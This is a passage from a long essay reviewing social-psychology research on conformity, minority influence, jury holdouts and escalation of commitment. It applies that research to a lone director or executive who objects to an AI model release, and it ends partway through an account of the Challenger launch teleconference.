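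Other researchers have found much the same. In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader reported an error rate of 33% in a close repetition with 210 students in Bern, using five confederates and six misleading rounds. They also cite a 1996 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Bond and Smith, in which 44 strict repetitions had an average error rate of 25%. Bond and Smith pooled 133 studies in all, according to Adetula, Adetula and colleagues in *Conformity*. People conformed less in the later studies, and more in collectivist cultures, where people tend to put group harmony ahead of their own wishes. All but 17 of the studies came from the United States and Europe, so there is weaker evidence for the cultural difference than for the basic effect.

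Adetula and colleagues report that the pressure on a lone dissenter stops growing noticeably after three or four opponents, so a director who faces three colleagues is probably in about as hard a position as one who faces nine.

Most subjects who gave way did so early. Of the 94 who went along with the group at least once, more than half had done so by the second misleading round, and only 7% gave way for the first time in the second half of the session. Those who yielded on the first misleading round went on to yield on an average of 7.6 of the remaining 11. Asch thought this might be because some people are more independent than others, or because people stick to the course set by their first answer, but he could not tell which. If the second reason accounts for even part of the pattern, a dissenter who lets the first doubtful claim pass out of politeness makes it harder for herself to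 contest the next one.

Some subjects compromised. On certain rounds the group chose the worst of the three lines, and another line was closer to the truth but still plainly wrong. When subjects erred on those rounds, they picked this in-between line 27.5% of the time. In a company, the equivalent might be a dissenter accepting a two-week delay that she thinks is far too short, or a release with a warning attached. She has then given up most of her objection, though she may not see it that way.

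### Doubting oneself

Asch and his assistants interviewed each subject straight after the session. At first, the subjects had wondered whether they had misunderstood the instructions or whether the lines formed an optical illusion. As the disagreement went on, many began to question their own eyes or minds. Of 54 subjects asked, 70% admitted that the others had made them doubt their accuracy. Few seriously suspected a trick, apparently because they had started worrying about themselves before they thought to suspect anyone else.

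Of 44 subjects, 82% said that the disagreement had concerned them, and those who held out were as concerned as those who gave way. A few held out even though they were convinced that the group was right, because the experimenter had asked them to report what they saw. Others, equally sure that they were mistaken, gave the group's answer because they didn't want to spoil the results. Both kinds of subject trusted the group's judgment over their own, but they had different ideas of what their job was. In the same way, a member of a safety committee could report that her test found a problem even if she thinks her colleagues are probably right.

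Asch's subjects who gave way did so for different reasons. Some wrongly decided that the others must be seeing correctly. This is informational influence, and it leads to a kind of conversion. Others knew that the group was wrong but gave its answer because they couldn't bear to stand out. This is normative influence, and it leads to compliance. Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in 1955, in an experiment that also tested commitment. A very few subjects insisted to the end that they had reported only what they saw. Asch gave no count of each type, and he thought that many subjects had several motives at once.

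When interviewers asked 58 of the subjects how often they had answered against their own first choice, the subjects underestimated the number by four on average, and some who had done so ten times remembered only two. Asch suspected that most of them did not want to admit it, and nobody in the study spoke of conforming as something to be proud of. Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, observe that people in most Western cultures regard conformity as weakness. Dissenters who explain years later why they recanted have the same motive to play down the pressure, so Ilya Sutskever's account of his reversal needs some caution even if he gave it honestly.

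People doubt themselves more when a question is hard, and raising the stakes can then make them conform more. When Franzen and Mader paid half of their students one Swiss franc for each correct answer about the lines, which were easy to judge, the error rate fell from 33% to 25%. They also review an experiment in which Baron and colleagues offered $20 to the most accurate eyewitnesses among 90 participants. The offer cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but raised it when the task was difficult. Bhanot and Williamson likewise found that people taking an online quiz chose the most popular answer more often when they could earn money for correct answers.

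Franzen and Mader think their result casts doubt on these earlier findings. But the results may not conflict, since someone who can't work out an answer and badly wants to be right has good reason to look at what others chose. If so, telling a safety committee how much depends on its decision will make a lone member more likely to hold out if she has seen the danger for herself, and more likely to give way if she hasn't.

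### When there is nothing to measure

A ruler would have settled the question of the lines, but directors who disagree about how much risk is acceptable have no such test. Franzen and Mader also asked their students five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, with the confederates all giving the same answer. Asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students said yes when the confederates said yes, and 29% said yes when the confederates said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

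Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38%, but it measures something different from the 33% for the lines, because it is the gap between students whom the group pushed towards yes and students whom it pushed towards no. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19 students in a hundred. Crutchfield's older, smaller experiment did include people who answered alone. Of those, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who believed that the rest of their group agreed.

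None of these people had to give up a position they had already taken. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) tested something closer to recanting. At home, 103 people, mostly women at a Polish university, read 20 short descriptions of someone doing something questionable, such as hitting a child with a spatula over bad grades or getting a job through a father's friend. They decided whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later, they judged the same people again in a laboratory, aloud, after three confederates. The experimenters had the confederates give the opposite of the participant's earlier answer every time. The participants reversed 43% of their judgments.

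That figure probably overstates what the group did, because the study had no comparison group that simply answered twice. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgments are fairly stable, citing earlier research in which ratings given about a week apart correlated at around 0.6 to 0.7. But they had deliberately picked cases that people find neither clearly acceptable nor clearly wrong. If opinions on such a case follow a bell curve and divide evenly between good and bad, a correlation of that size means that about 25 to 30% of people would switch sides without any pressure. Their statistical test doesn't solve this problem, because it compares how many people moved from good to bad with how many moved the other way, and the confederates were pushing in both directions.

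On those assumptions, the live group accounted for perhaps 15 of the 43 points. Opinion on some cases was lopsided, which would make spontaneous switching rarer and the group's share larger. In a second experiment, 138 British students faced three computer-generated figures in virtual reality instead of a live group. They reversed 30% of their judgments when they thought humans controlled the figures and 26% when they thought an AI did. Both rates are about what one would expect without any pressure, so this experiment is weak evidence on whether machines can make people recant.

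Participants in the live experiment held firmer when the case involved harm, reversing 32% of those judgments, against 52% for unfairness and 46% to 48% for disloyalty, disrespect and impurity. But a safety objection may not hold up better than most just because it is about harm. The participants were almost as firm about bad manners, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema, and in virtual reality the difference mostly disappeared.

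Bocian and colleagues did not ask participants for their private opinion again after the group session, so nobody knows how many had changed their minds. Participants had given their first answers on a web form that the others had not seen, so they could give way without publicly contradicting themselves, unlike a dissenter who has already objected aloud.

### Being argued with

Colleagues usually argue their case, and their arguments may be good, so it is hard to tell whether someone who gives way after a discussion has yielded to pressure or learned something. Mallinson and Hatemi, whose work Franzen and Mader summarise, compared the two a little more directly. They asked 58 people for their opinion on a local political issue. Some then discussed it face to face in a group for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38% of them changed their minds. The rest only read information that contradicted their opinion,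 and 8% of them changed their minds.

Some of the 30-point difference must come from the presence of other people. But a discussion, unlike a written text, lets people ask questions and hear answers to their objections, so we can't attribute the whole difference to pressure. The study was also small.

Stanley Schachter's 1951 experiment is the classic study of how a group talks to a member who won't give way. He set up clubs of male students and had each discuss the case of a young delinquent named Johnny Rocco. Members had to choose his treatment on a scale from affection to punishment. Three people in each club secretly worked for Schachter. One agreed with the prevailing view throughout, another held the opposite extreme throughout, and the third started at the opposite extreme but let the others gradually persuade him.

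The members directed a growing share of their remarks at the holdout as the discussion went on, and said less to the man who was changing his mind once he had moved closer to their view. So a lone dissenter in a meeting soon has to answer everyone. She has to defend every part of her case, while each colleague defends only the part he raised. This wears her down whether or not their arguments are good.

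### Being disliked

After the discussion, Schachter asked the members whom they would keep if the club had to shrink. They ranked the holdout last, and they tended to give him a dull job on the correspondence committee rather than a place on the executive committee. The man who had started out just as extreme but gave in was about as welcome as the man who had agreed all along.

No one has to tell a dissenter that the group will take her back in full if she recants, because she can see how it treats others who come round. The group's forgiveness also makes recanting look harmless to everyone watching, including the next person with a doubt.

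The evidence for this rejection is decent but weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one replication, by Wesselmann and colleagues in 2014. Their groups also voted against the holdout, but the effect was smaller. The researchers did not find Schachter's difference in committee jobs, and their data on who spoke to whom showed only a trend in the same direction as his.

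Rejection can make a dissenter give way or dig in. Heerdink, van Kleef and colleagues (2015) tested its effect in *Emotional reactions to deviance in groups*, using psychology students in Amsterdam. The students believed they were discussing by computer how much of their reading should be journal articles rather than textbooks, but a program played the other members, all of whom disagreed with the student. Some wrote mildly friendly messages, and others wrote angry ones with words such as "ridiculous" and a scowling emoticon. Each student replied with a statement, then voted on a proposal that favoured the group's side.

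In both experiments, each additional angry message made the students feel slightly more rejected. The effect on their votes was less consistent. The table shows the share who voted with the group, combining the different group sizes in the first experiment.

| Number of angry members | First experiment, private vote | Second experiment, private vote | Second experiment, public vote |
|---|---|---|---|
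| 0 | 25% | 48% | 67% |
| 1 | 45% | 47% | 64% |
| 2 | 47% | 57% | 54% |
| 3 | 46% | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 47% | not tested | not tested |

In the pooled counts from Heerdink and colleagues' first experiment, one angry member nearly doubled the share of students who gave way, and further anger added almost nothing. The paper describes a steady rise in conformity as anger increased, but the counts look more like a single jump. In the second experiment, anger made no reliable difference. Public votes went the group's way more often than private ones (59% against 49%), but with little more than a hundred students in each condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

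The students' feelings may explain the mixed results. In both experiments, students who felt more rejected were less likely to vote with the group, although the evidence from the first experiment was marginal. The group's anger seems to have pushed some students towards the group directly while driving others away by making them feel unwanted. Students who felt rejected tended to come round only if their opinions were already fairly close to the group's and they thought the others would see their vote. Heerdink and colleagues found this exception in an exploratory analysis, not in the test they had planned, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

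It makes sense that a person would recant to win back acceptance only if she wants it and the others will notice. Sutskever, who had worked for years among the people who were angry with him, recanted, and Helen Toner did not. These results would predict that difference, but two cases are too few to prove anything.

### Being ignored

In Schachter's clubs that were close-knit and cared about the topic, the members who disliked the holdout most eventually talked to him less. They had apparently given up on persuading him and begun to treat him as an outsider. This is one of the least supported findings, since the 2014 replication showed only a weak trend.

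Being left out is unpleasant even among strangers. Psychologists often study it with Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Heerdink and colleagues cite a review of 98 such experiments, in which exclusion had, if anything, a slightly smaller effect with three other players than with two. Excluded people may try to please the group or turn against it, depending on whether they think the group might accept them again.

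None of these experimenters measured whether an ignored dissenter withdraws her objection. She may well keep it, since taking it back gains her nothing once nobody is listening, but the group no longer needs her to recant. A group that is still arguing with her has at least not set her objection aside. If the chair instead says that everyone has heard the concern and moves to the next item, the release goes ahead just as if she had given in.

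### How much people hold out

Critics of this research point out that Asch's subjects gave the right answer against a unanimous group on nearly two-thirds of the misleading rounds. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Griggs looked at 20 recent textbooks and found that 16 reported that about 75% of subjects went along with the group at least once, but none reported that 95% defied it at least once.

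The 95% figure is encouraging if a committee needs to hear a warning only once. But a dissenter trying to delay a release may have to hold out through several discussions in one week, and the release can go ahead as soon as she gives way in any of them. The 24% who never yielded are the better comparison for her.

Hodges (2014), in *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, objects to the idea that the people who gave way were cowards. On his reading, the typical subject, who disagreed nine times and agreed three times, told the truth most of the time and occasionally repeated the others' answer to show that he took them seriously. People who always contradict a group can seem arrogant, and the group may stop believing them. Hodges adds that the subjects almost certainly did not plan this.

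Some subjects may well have behaved this way, but the evidence for it is thin. Nine and three are the figures for the median subject, and only 17 of the 123 had exactly that score. The rest ranged from people who never went along to six who always did. In the interviews, many of those who gave way said they had feared looking foolish or defective, and one who had gone along on every round said he was a little ashamed, which are not feelings that tact usually causes.

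Hodges's account may fit experienced executives better than students. A research chief might concede small points all year so that colleagues will listen when she objects to something serious. This works only if she can recognise the serious case. In the laboratory, every round was equally unimportant, so the subjects never had to choose when to stand firm.

### From students to directors

The laboratory groups differed from a board or an executive team in several ways, and the differences don't all push in the same direction.

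Status almost certainly adds to the pressure, but these experiments don't measure how much, because the confederates were fellow students or people the participants took for equals. An executive may be contradicting the person who sets her pay and can dismiss her. Directors are better placed, since the chief executive answers to them.

Financial incentives probably add to the pressure to give way. The Swiss students earned more by being right, whereas people who hold shares or expect a bonus usually earn more if the launch goes ahead. An outside director with no shares doesn't face this pressure, and she may also lose less if the company punishes her.

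The effect of friendship is harder to judge. Franzen and Mader point out that their students did not know the confederates, and they leave open whether friends would put more pressure on a dissenter or tolerate her more easily. At one of Asch's three colleges, the confederates were often the subject's acquaintances and sometimes his friends. Subjects there seemed the most torn, yet they gave wrong answers only 33% of the time, against 43% and 39% at the other two colleges, though the differences could have been due to chance. Students at that college had also grown up with teachers and parents who valued independence highly, which may have offset the pull of friendship. On balance, friendship probably makes holding out harder, since the dissenter will have to face the same people again. Schachter also found that close-knit clubs rejected their holdouts more strongly than looser ones did.

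Asch's task was trivial, so a safety dissenter could be either more or less likely to give way than his subjects were. One subject who went along with the group on every round told Asch that he would not have done so on a political question. The Swiss results suggest that people overestimate their independence on such questions, although those students may never have thought much about the ones they were asked. A person who believes that a system could kill people has a much stronger reason to hold out than someone comparing lines. But her colleagues also have more to lose if she succeeds, and they will press her for days instead of 20 minutes.

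Age and practice in arguing may give most directors and executives less of an advantage over students than one would expect. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness to new experience had a clear link with holding out. They used short questionnaires and want to see the openness result repeated. Still, a company probably can't solve the problem by appointing people with strong personalities.

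Expertise may matter most in whether a dissenter holds out. Subjects in the line experiments held out as often as they did because they could see the answer. A researcher who has watched a model fail a test, and can make it fail again, is in a similar position. A director who has only read a summary is more like the participants in the harder tasks, who relied on the group more as the stakes rose. She may often be right to rely on her colleagues if they know more than she does and have examined the evidence separately.

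The laboratory figure of a quarter to a third is probably too low for an executive who reports to the person pressing for the launch and relies on other people's test results, and too high for an outside director who owns no shares and has seen the failure herself.

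## What does a lone dissenter achieve by holding out?

A dissenter who holds out usually loses the vote anyway, but she might still affect the majority's thinking or decision. Without that effect, the group would lose little if she recanted, and she could reasonably spare herself the strain. The effect that a small, outnumbered faction has on the majority is called minority influence. In laboratory studies it is real but small, people often conceal that they have been influenced, and the effect nearly vanishes when the dissenters waver.

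### Why consistency matters

Solomon Asch had shown how a majority sways one person. According to *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016), Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, wanted to explain how people with no authority or credibility sometimes convince everyone else, as Galileo and the suffragettes did.

In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux reversed Asch's design by putting two confederates in groups of six. After a colour test showed that everyone had normal vision, the members named aloud the colours of a series of slides, all of them blue and differing only in brightness. According to the education site tutor2u, 172 women took part and each group saw 36 slides. In some groups the confederates called every slide green, and in others they called 24 green and 12 blue. Control groups had no confederates.

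Moscovici and Lage ran the experiment again in 1976 and added groups in which four confederates faced two real participants. The table shows how often the real participants said "green".

| Confederates in the group | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Two, always saying "green" | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Two, sometimes saying "blue" | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Four, always saying "green" | not tested | 40.16% |
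| Four, sometimes saying "blue" | not tested | 12.07% |

Two people who consistently gave an obviously wrong answer changed about one in twelve of the other people's answers, while two who gave the correct answer a third of the time changed almost none.

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, explain the difference by what the majority infers about the dissenter. People first assume that she is mistaken. If she persists and refuses to compromise, they become persuaded that she is sure. If they also can't attribute her answer to poor eyesight or bad motives, they begin to suspect that she has seen something, and they check the slide again.

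A dissenter who recants gives her colleagues a reason to stop checking, because they can conclude that she was never very sure. None of these experiments had a dissenter recant outright, but a full reversal presumably does at least as much damage as wavering. Recanting may also weaken her allies. *Minority Influence* (Prislin, 2022) counts agreement within a minority as part of what makes it influential. When Ilya Sutskever publicly regretted firing Sam Altman, the other three directors probably lost credibility as well as his vote, since anyone who doubted their judgment could now cite a director who had sided with them and regretted it.

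A dissenter can vary her answers and still be consistent if they follow a clear rule. In a 1974 experiment by Charlan Nemeth, an American psychologist, and two colleagues, some confederates called every slide green. Others followed a pattern, such as "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones. Participants thought the second group were more confident and gave more "green" answers after hearing them. This matters for a dissenter who has good reason to change her mind. If she has said which test result would satisfy her, and she withdraws her objection when that result arrives, her colleagues can see the rule she is following and can still believe her next time.

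A dissenter's tone also affects how far others move. Gabriel Mugny gave people political texts by minority groups that took equally firm positions, but some texts worded their demands with "absolutely" and others with "rather". Readers thought the two kinds equally consistent, but generally moved further towards the milder ones. In a few experiments, a rigid minority moved people away from its position.

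### Influence that nobody sees

The women's judgements in the 1969 experiment changed more than their public answers showed. Afterwards, each woman named the colours of discs ranging from blue to green, working alone in what she thought was a separate study. Those who had sat with the consistent pair called more of the discs green than the control group did. Moscovici and Personnaz report that this effect was stronger among women who had never said "green" in front of the others.

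Wood et al. (1994), in *Minority Influence*, pooled 97 experiments and found the same general pattern. Minorities had the most effect on answers that the minority could not see and that were only indirectly related to its position. They had less effect on people's private views of the question itself and on what people said in public. Wood et al. suggest that people avoid aligning themselves with someone the group regards as deviant. Minorities also had more influence when others saw them as especially consistent.

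If the same holds in a company, colleagues whom a dissenter has moved may vote against her and then, three months later, ask for more testing of a different model. She may never learn that she influenced them, and they may not realize it either. In Moscovici and Personnaz's own experiment, no participant admitted that the confederate had influenced her.

Moscovici went further and argued that minorities change what people privately see, while majorities change only what they say. To test this, he and Personnaz used afterimages, the complementary colour that people see on a white screen after staring at a coloured slide. Green leaves a more purple afterimage than blue does. People who had heard a supposed minority member call a blue slide green reported afterimages closer to purple, but people who thought she spoke for the majority did not. When Doms and Van Avermaet repeated the experiment,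 majorities produced the same shift. Robin Martin later traced the shift to people looking harder at the slide, which contained a good deal of green light. Butera and colleagues report that the meta-analysis also did not support the claim that majorities affect only public answers.

So minorities probably have no special power over private belief. But in Martin's explanation, hearing a strange answer made people examine the evidence more closely, which may be what a safety dissenter wants.

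These experiments don't translate directly to a board. Prislin points out that in most of them, people considered a minority's opinion on their own. In groups that had to reach a joint decision, minorities have often changed members' stated positions on the question at issue, though Prislin describes outright victories as rare. Wood, Pool and colleagues note in *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (1996) that experimenters have usually defined minorities as people with no special competence or status. A research chief has both, so the laboratory figures may understate her influence.

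Mugny repeated an Asch-like experiment after telling some participants that the task involved optical illusions. Among those participants, the minority had no effect, even on private judgments, while the majority began to change private judgments as well. Once people know that one side must be making an error, they apparently assume it is the smaller side. This counts against a lone dissenter in a dispute over whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because one side must be wrong about that too. She is therefore better placed if she can show her colleagues the failed test than if she can only keep insisting that the model failed.

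### Better thinking, even from a mistaken dissenter

Nemeth disagreed with Moscovici about the benefit of dissent. She argued that people who face a disagreeing majority become anxious and concentrate on the majority's answer, while people who face a disagreeing minority are calmer, because it can't punish them, and look at the problem from more angles. They may then find a good answer that neither side had proposed.

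In 1983, Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler tested how majorities and minorities influence problem solving in groups of six. Participants had to say which of six complicated drawings contained a given figure. Three did, but only one was easy to spot. In each group, either four or two members were confederates, who named the easy drawing and a difficult one. The difficult one was right in some groups and wrong in others. People facing four confederates tended to copy their two answers. People facing two confederates found more correct drawings that nobody had mentioned, whether or not the confederates had been right. Their wrong answers did not increase, so they were not simply guessing more. In later experiments, Nemeth found that people who had heard a minority view remembered more, tried more strategies and looked for information on all sides of an issue.

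If this carries over to AI leadership groups, a dissenter's objection can be useful even if it is wrong. A safety committee that rechecks the test results to refute her may find a different problem. But the participants were strangers doing short tasks, and the minority had two members rather than one.

Results are more mixed for groups that work together for longer. Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor (2017), in *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, studied 92 groups of Dutch students who had worked together for a semester. Each group drew a map of how the course's main ideas fitted together, and the researchers scored the map's complexity. The students then rated how often one or two members had expressed completely different ideas and how far the group had accepted each member.

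Dissent correlated only weakly with the complexity of the map (0.14). After the researchers controlled for group size, share of women and level of acceptance, more dissent went with a more complex map in groups with average or high acceptance, but made no reliable difference in groups with low acceptance. Groups with more dissent also tended to have less acceptance, so dissent tended to undermine the conditions in which it helped.

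This supports Nemeth moderately at best. A complex map need not be accurate. The students also rated their group after finishing the map, so those pleased with the result may have remembered the arguments more favorably. Still, the finding about acceptance is plausible, since a committee that has stopped listening to its dissenter is unlikely to think better just because she is present.

Curşeu and colleagues also describe an older theory, in which members earn credit with a group by conforming and use it up when they dissent. In one test of this theory against Moscovici's, dissent worked best when the dissenter had first gone along with the group. That gives some support for conceding small points early, but none for recanting, where the dissent comes before the conformity.

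### Outnumbered jurors

Juries provide good real-world evidence of what happens when people are outnumbered in a decision that matters. American felony juries generally have to be unanimous, so a juror who disagrees must win the others over, give way or prevent a verdict. If the jury can't agree, it "hangs", and the prosecutor may bring the case again.

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared juries' first ballots with their verdicts and found that the side with the early majority nearly always won. They wrote that deliberation "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined". They also concluded that jurors who held out alone at the end had generally started with others on their side.

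*A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) later reported similar figures, using questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in felony cases in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Juries convicted 89% of the time when at least eight of twelve jurors first voted to convict, and acquitted 87% of the time when a similar majority first voted to acquit. Early majorities may not win by pressure, though, because strong evidence would produce both a lopsided first ballot and the matching verdict.

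Waters and Hans asked each juror what the verdict would have been if it had been entirely up to them. The answers of 351 jurors, about 10%, differed from their jury's verdict or, if the jury hung, from what most of its members wanted. (The figure in the paper's abstract is over a third of jurors, but its tables give 10% of jurors, spread over 38% of juries.) Of the 351, 269 (roughly three in four) had gone along with the others, and 82 had held out until the jury hung.

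Many of those 269 may have had good reason to give way. Some jurors probably took the question to mean the verdict they favoured before the discussion, in which case their colleagues may have persuaded them. Those who gave way had been less certain of their first vote and found the decision harder than other jurors did. More than 40% of them said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about 25% of the rest. The 269 therefore include both jurors who were persuaded and jurors who only went along, and the questionnaire answers don't show which were which. The 351 also exclude anyone who started in the minority and won, since the jury's verdict then matched their own.

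Jurors who wanted to acquit held out more often (35%) than those who wanted to convict (12.5%). The burden of proof may explain much of this difference. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a juror who still has a reasonable doubt can say the rules support her. By analogy, a safety dissenter is probably in a stronger position if the company must show that a model is safe than if she must show that it's dangerous.

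Although the holdouts had prevented a verdict, they rated their own influence lower than either the majority or the jurors who gave way did. They also reported more conflict and thought the others were less open-minded.

In a pilot study, *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, Cohen and Berryessa (2026) ran seven mock juries over Zoom, each with five students and a confederate, for a total of 35 students. The defendant was a therapist who had failed to report suspected child abuse. The confederate gave her verdict last, and if the five students agreed, she took the opposite side and argued for it. She did this in six of the seven juries, always for acquittal.

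Before the discussions, 29 students had privately chosen "guilty" and six "not guilty". Afterwards, all 34 who answered chose "guilty", so the confederate won nobody over and all six who had agreed with her changed sides. But she wasn't really a holdout, because her instructions allowed her to join the others after some discussion, and in one jury she accepted their reasoning. The discussions in which she dissented lasted 6 to 12 minutes. Every jury had a confederate, so there is no comparison group, and with so few juries the results are only suggestive.

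Five of the six students who had privately favoured acquittal sat in juries where she dissented. She dissented only if no student had already spoken up for acquittal, so those five had apparently abandoned their view, or kept it to themselves, before anyone argued with them. They had heard the case read out a second time after first favouring acquittal, which may have changed some minds. The sixth student argued for acquittal aloud. That jury talked for 16 minutes, the longest of the seven, before the student gave way.

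### One dissenter or two

Moscovici thought a lone dissenter had an advantage over a small faction, because one person can't contradict herself as easily as several people can contradict one another. Nemeth added that a person standing alone attracts more attention and seems braver. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, argued instead that larger minorities have more influence, just as larger majorities do, with each extra person adding less than the one before.

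In a 1977 experiment, Nemeth and two colleagues placed one, two, three or four confederates among six real participants and had the confederates call blue slides "blue-green". Even with a single confederate, participants answered "blue-green" more often than the control group did. Three confederates had more effect than one or two, and four had no more effect than three. Latane and Wolf reanalysed the data and found that influence grew roughly with the square root of the minority's size, which would make two dissenters about 1.4 times as influential as one. They warn that the estimate is rough because everyone answered aloud, so each participant who adopted the minority's answer enlarged the minority.

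A second dissenter probably matters mainly because she helps the first hold out. When Asch gave his subjects one partner who answered correctly, they went along with the majority 13% of the time instead of 33%. The jury findings are consistent with this. Juries that reached a verdict over someone's private disagreement most often had just one such dissenter, but half of the hung juries had three or more. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (2025) describes a similar effect in a network experiment. The seven minority members of a group drifted towards the majority more slowly, and pulled it further towards their own view, when they were linked to one another.

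A lone dissenter who holds out can influence the others about as much as a member of a dissenting pair can, but she is much less likely to hold out.

### What the voting rule changes

Under a unanimity rule, a dissenter who holds out can stop the decision. That power also brings pressure, because the majority can't ignore her and has to change her mind or wear her down. On a seven-point scale of how much time and effort the jury had spent persuading people to agree, holdouts in Waters and Hans's study gave an average of 6.3, against 4.6 for jurors in the majority.

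A unanimity rule may help a pair of dissenters more than a lone one. A commentator for FindLaw, a legal information site, argues that requiring unanimity may just turn an 11-to-1 jury vote into 12 to 0. At 10 to 2, the two can support each other, and the ten have to listen, if only to work out how to persuade them. Unanimity also exposes the group to the unilateralist's curse, because it gives every member a veto.

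Under majority rule, one vote against changes the outcome only if the others are nearly evenly split. On a board of seven, a director who opposes a release needs three more votes to stop it. The others can end the discussion once they have four votes, so she has less time to make them think than she would under unanimity. But they don't need her to recant. She can lose 6 to 1, and because her vote blocked nothing, a colleague who calls her obstructive is objecting only to her opinion. Majority rule is therefore easier for someone who mainly wants to keep her judgment intact.

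Company boards normally decide by majority vote. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a decision needs the votes of a majority of the directors present at a meeting, as long as enough attend, unless the company's charter or bylaws require more. Board committees work in much the same way.

Under Delaware law, a board or committee may act without a meeting only if every member consents in writing or electronically. Companies often do this for business they regard as routine. A lone director who declines to sign can't block a release, but if the decision needs the board's approval, the others must then hold a meeting, where she can make her objection before they outvote her.

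## Why is it harder to object once a project is far along?

The students in the line experiments had no history with the question they were asked, but a director who objects to a release has usually approved the project several times already, and so have the colleagues who disagree with her. By then the company has spent most of the money and announced a date.

A project's history can lead to escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing or risky course because of what they have already put in. This affects both the majority, who want to press on, and the dissenter, who has to turn against her own earlier decisions.

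### Having made the first decision

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, first demonstrated the effect in 1976. His participants imagined that they were executives at a company with falling income. Some chose whether its consumer or industrial products line would get an extra $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results. In half the cases the funded line had recovered while the other kept losing money, and in the rest it was the other way round. Finally, the participants divided another $20 million between the two lines.

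Staw's participants gave far more to the failing line if they had picked it themselves, even though the results gave them the same reasons to invest whoever had made the first choice. He attributed this to self-justification, since backing the line again let them avoid admitting that they had been wrong.

The effect has been hard to replicate. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of Staw's materials to 365 people and found no sign of it. Participants gave more to whichever line was doing well. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) had also found little evidence of escalation in seven comparisons using marketing decisions. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

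Staw asked the participants who made the first choice to justify it briefly, but Białek and colleagues left out this step. Perhaps people become attached to a choice more by defending it than by making it. Nobody has shown this, but if it is true, AI executives are more exposed to this effect than Staw's participants, because they defend their projects for months to staff, investors and the press.

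### Money, time and reputation already spent

Evidence is stronger for sunk costs, meaning money and time that nobody can get back. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation and found strong evidence that people invest more in a course of action when they have already spent more on it. According to *The psychology of project termination*, researchers have studied sunk costs, self-justification and how near the project is to completion much more than other causes of escalation.

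A meta-analysis depends on the studies available to it, and many of these used imaginary money. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse when they made real choices. Sunk costs are therefore safer to treat as a common influence on such decisions than as a law of human behaviour.

People may keep a project going because others would think less of them for stopping, even when everyone understands that sunk costs are no reason to continue. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication in which 2,754 American adults rated people deciding whether to continue an investment. When there had been an earlier investment, participants rated those who invested more as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed.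 A dissenter who proposes stopping when a project is far along may therefore look like a worse colleague than one who proposed it at the start, even if her evidence is better.

### The Challenger teleconference

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the space shuttle Challenger accident, questioned the people involved in one of the best-documented late objections in engineering. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between a booster's segments. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversaw its work.

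On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. NASA planned to launch Challenger the next morning, when the forecast was 26°F (about −3°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (about 12°C). After that flight, engineers had found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.

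At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's people in Utah joined a telephone conference with managers in Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint. He compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and he replied that a colder launch had shown much more of it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

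George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran Marshall's booster project, asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president in charge of the booster programme, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He also complained that evening, though he could not remember exactly when, that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said they might not be able to launch until April under such a rule.

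Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the discussion in Utah lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager there, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Each stopped when he saw he was not getting through.

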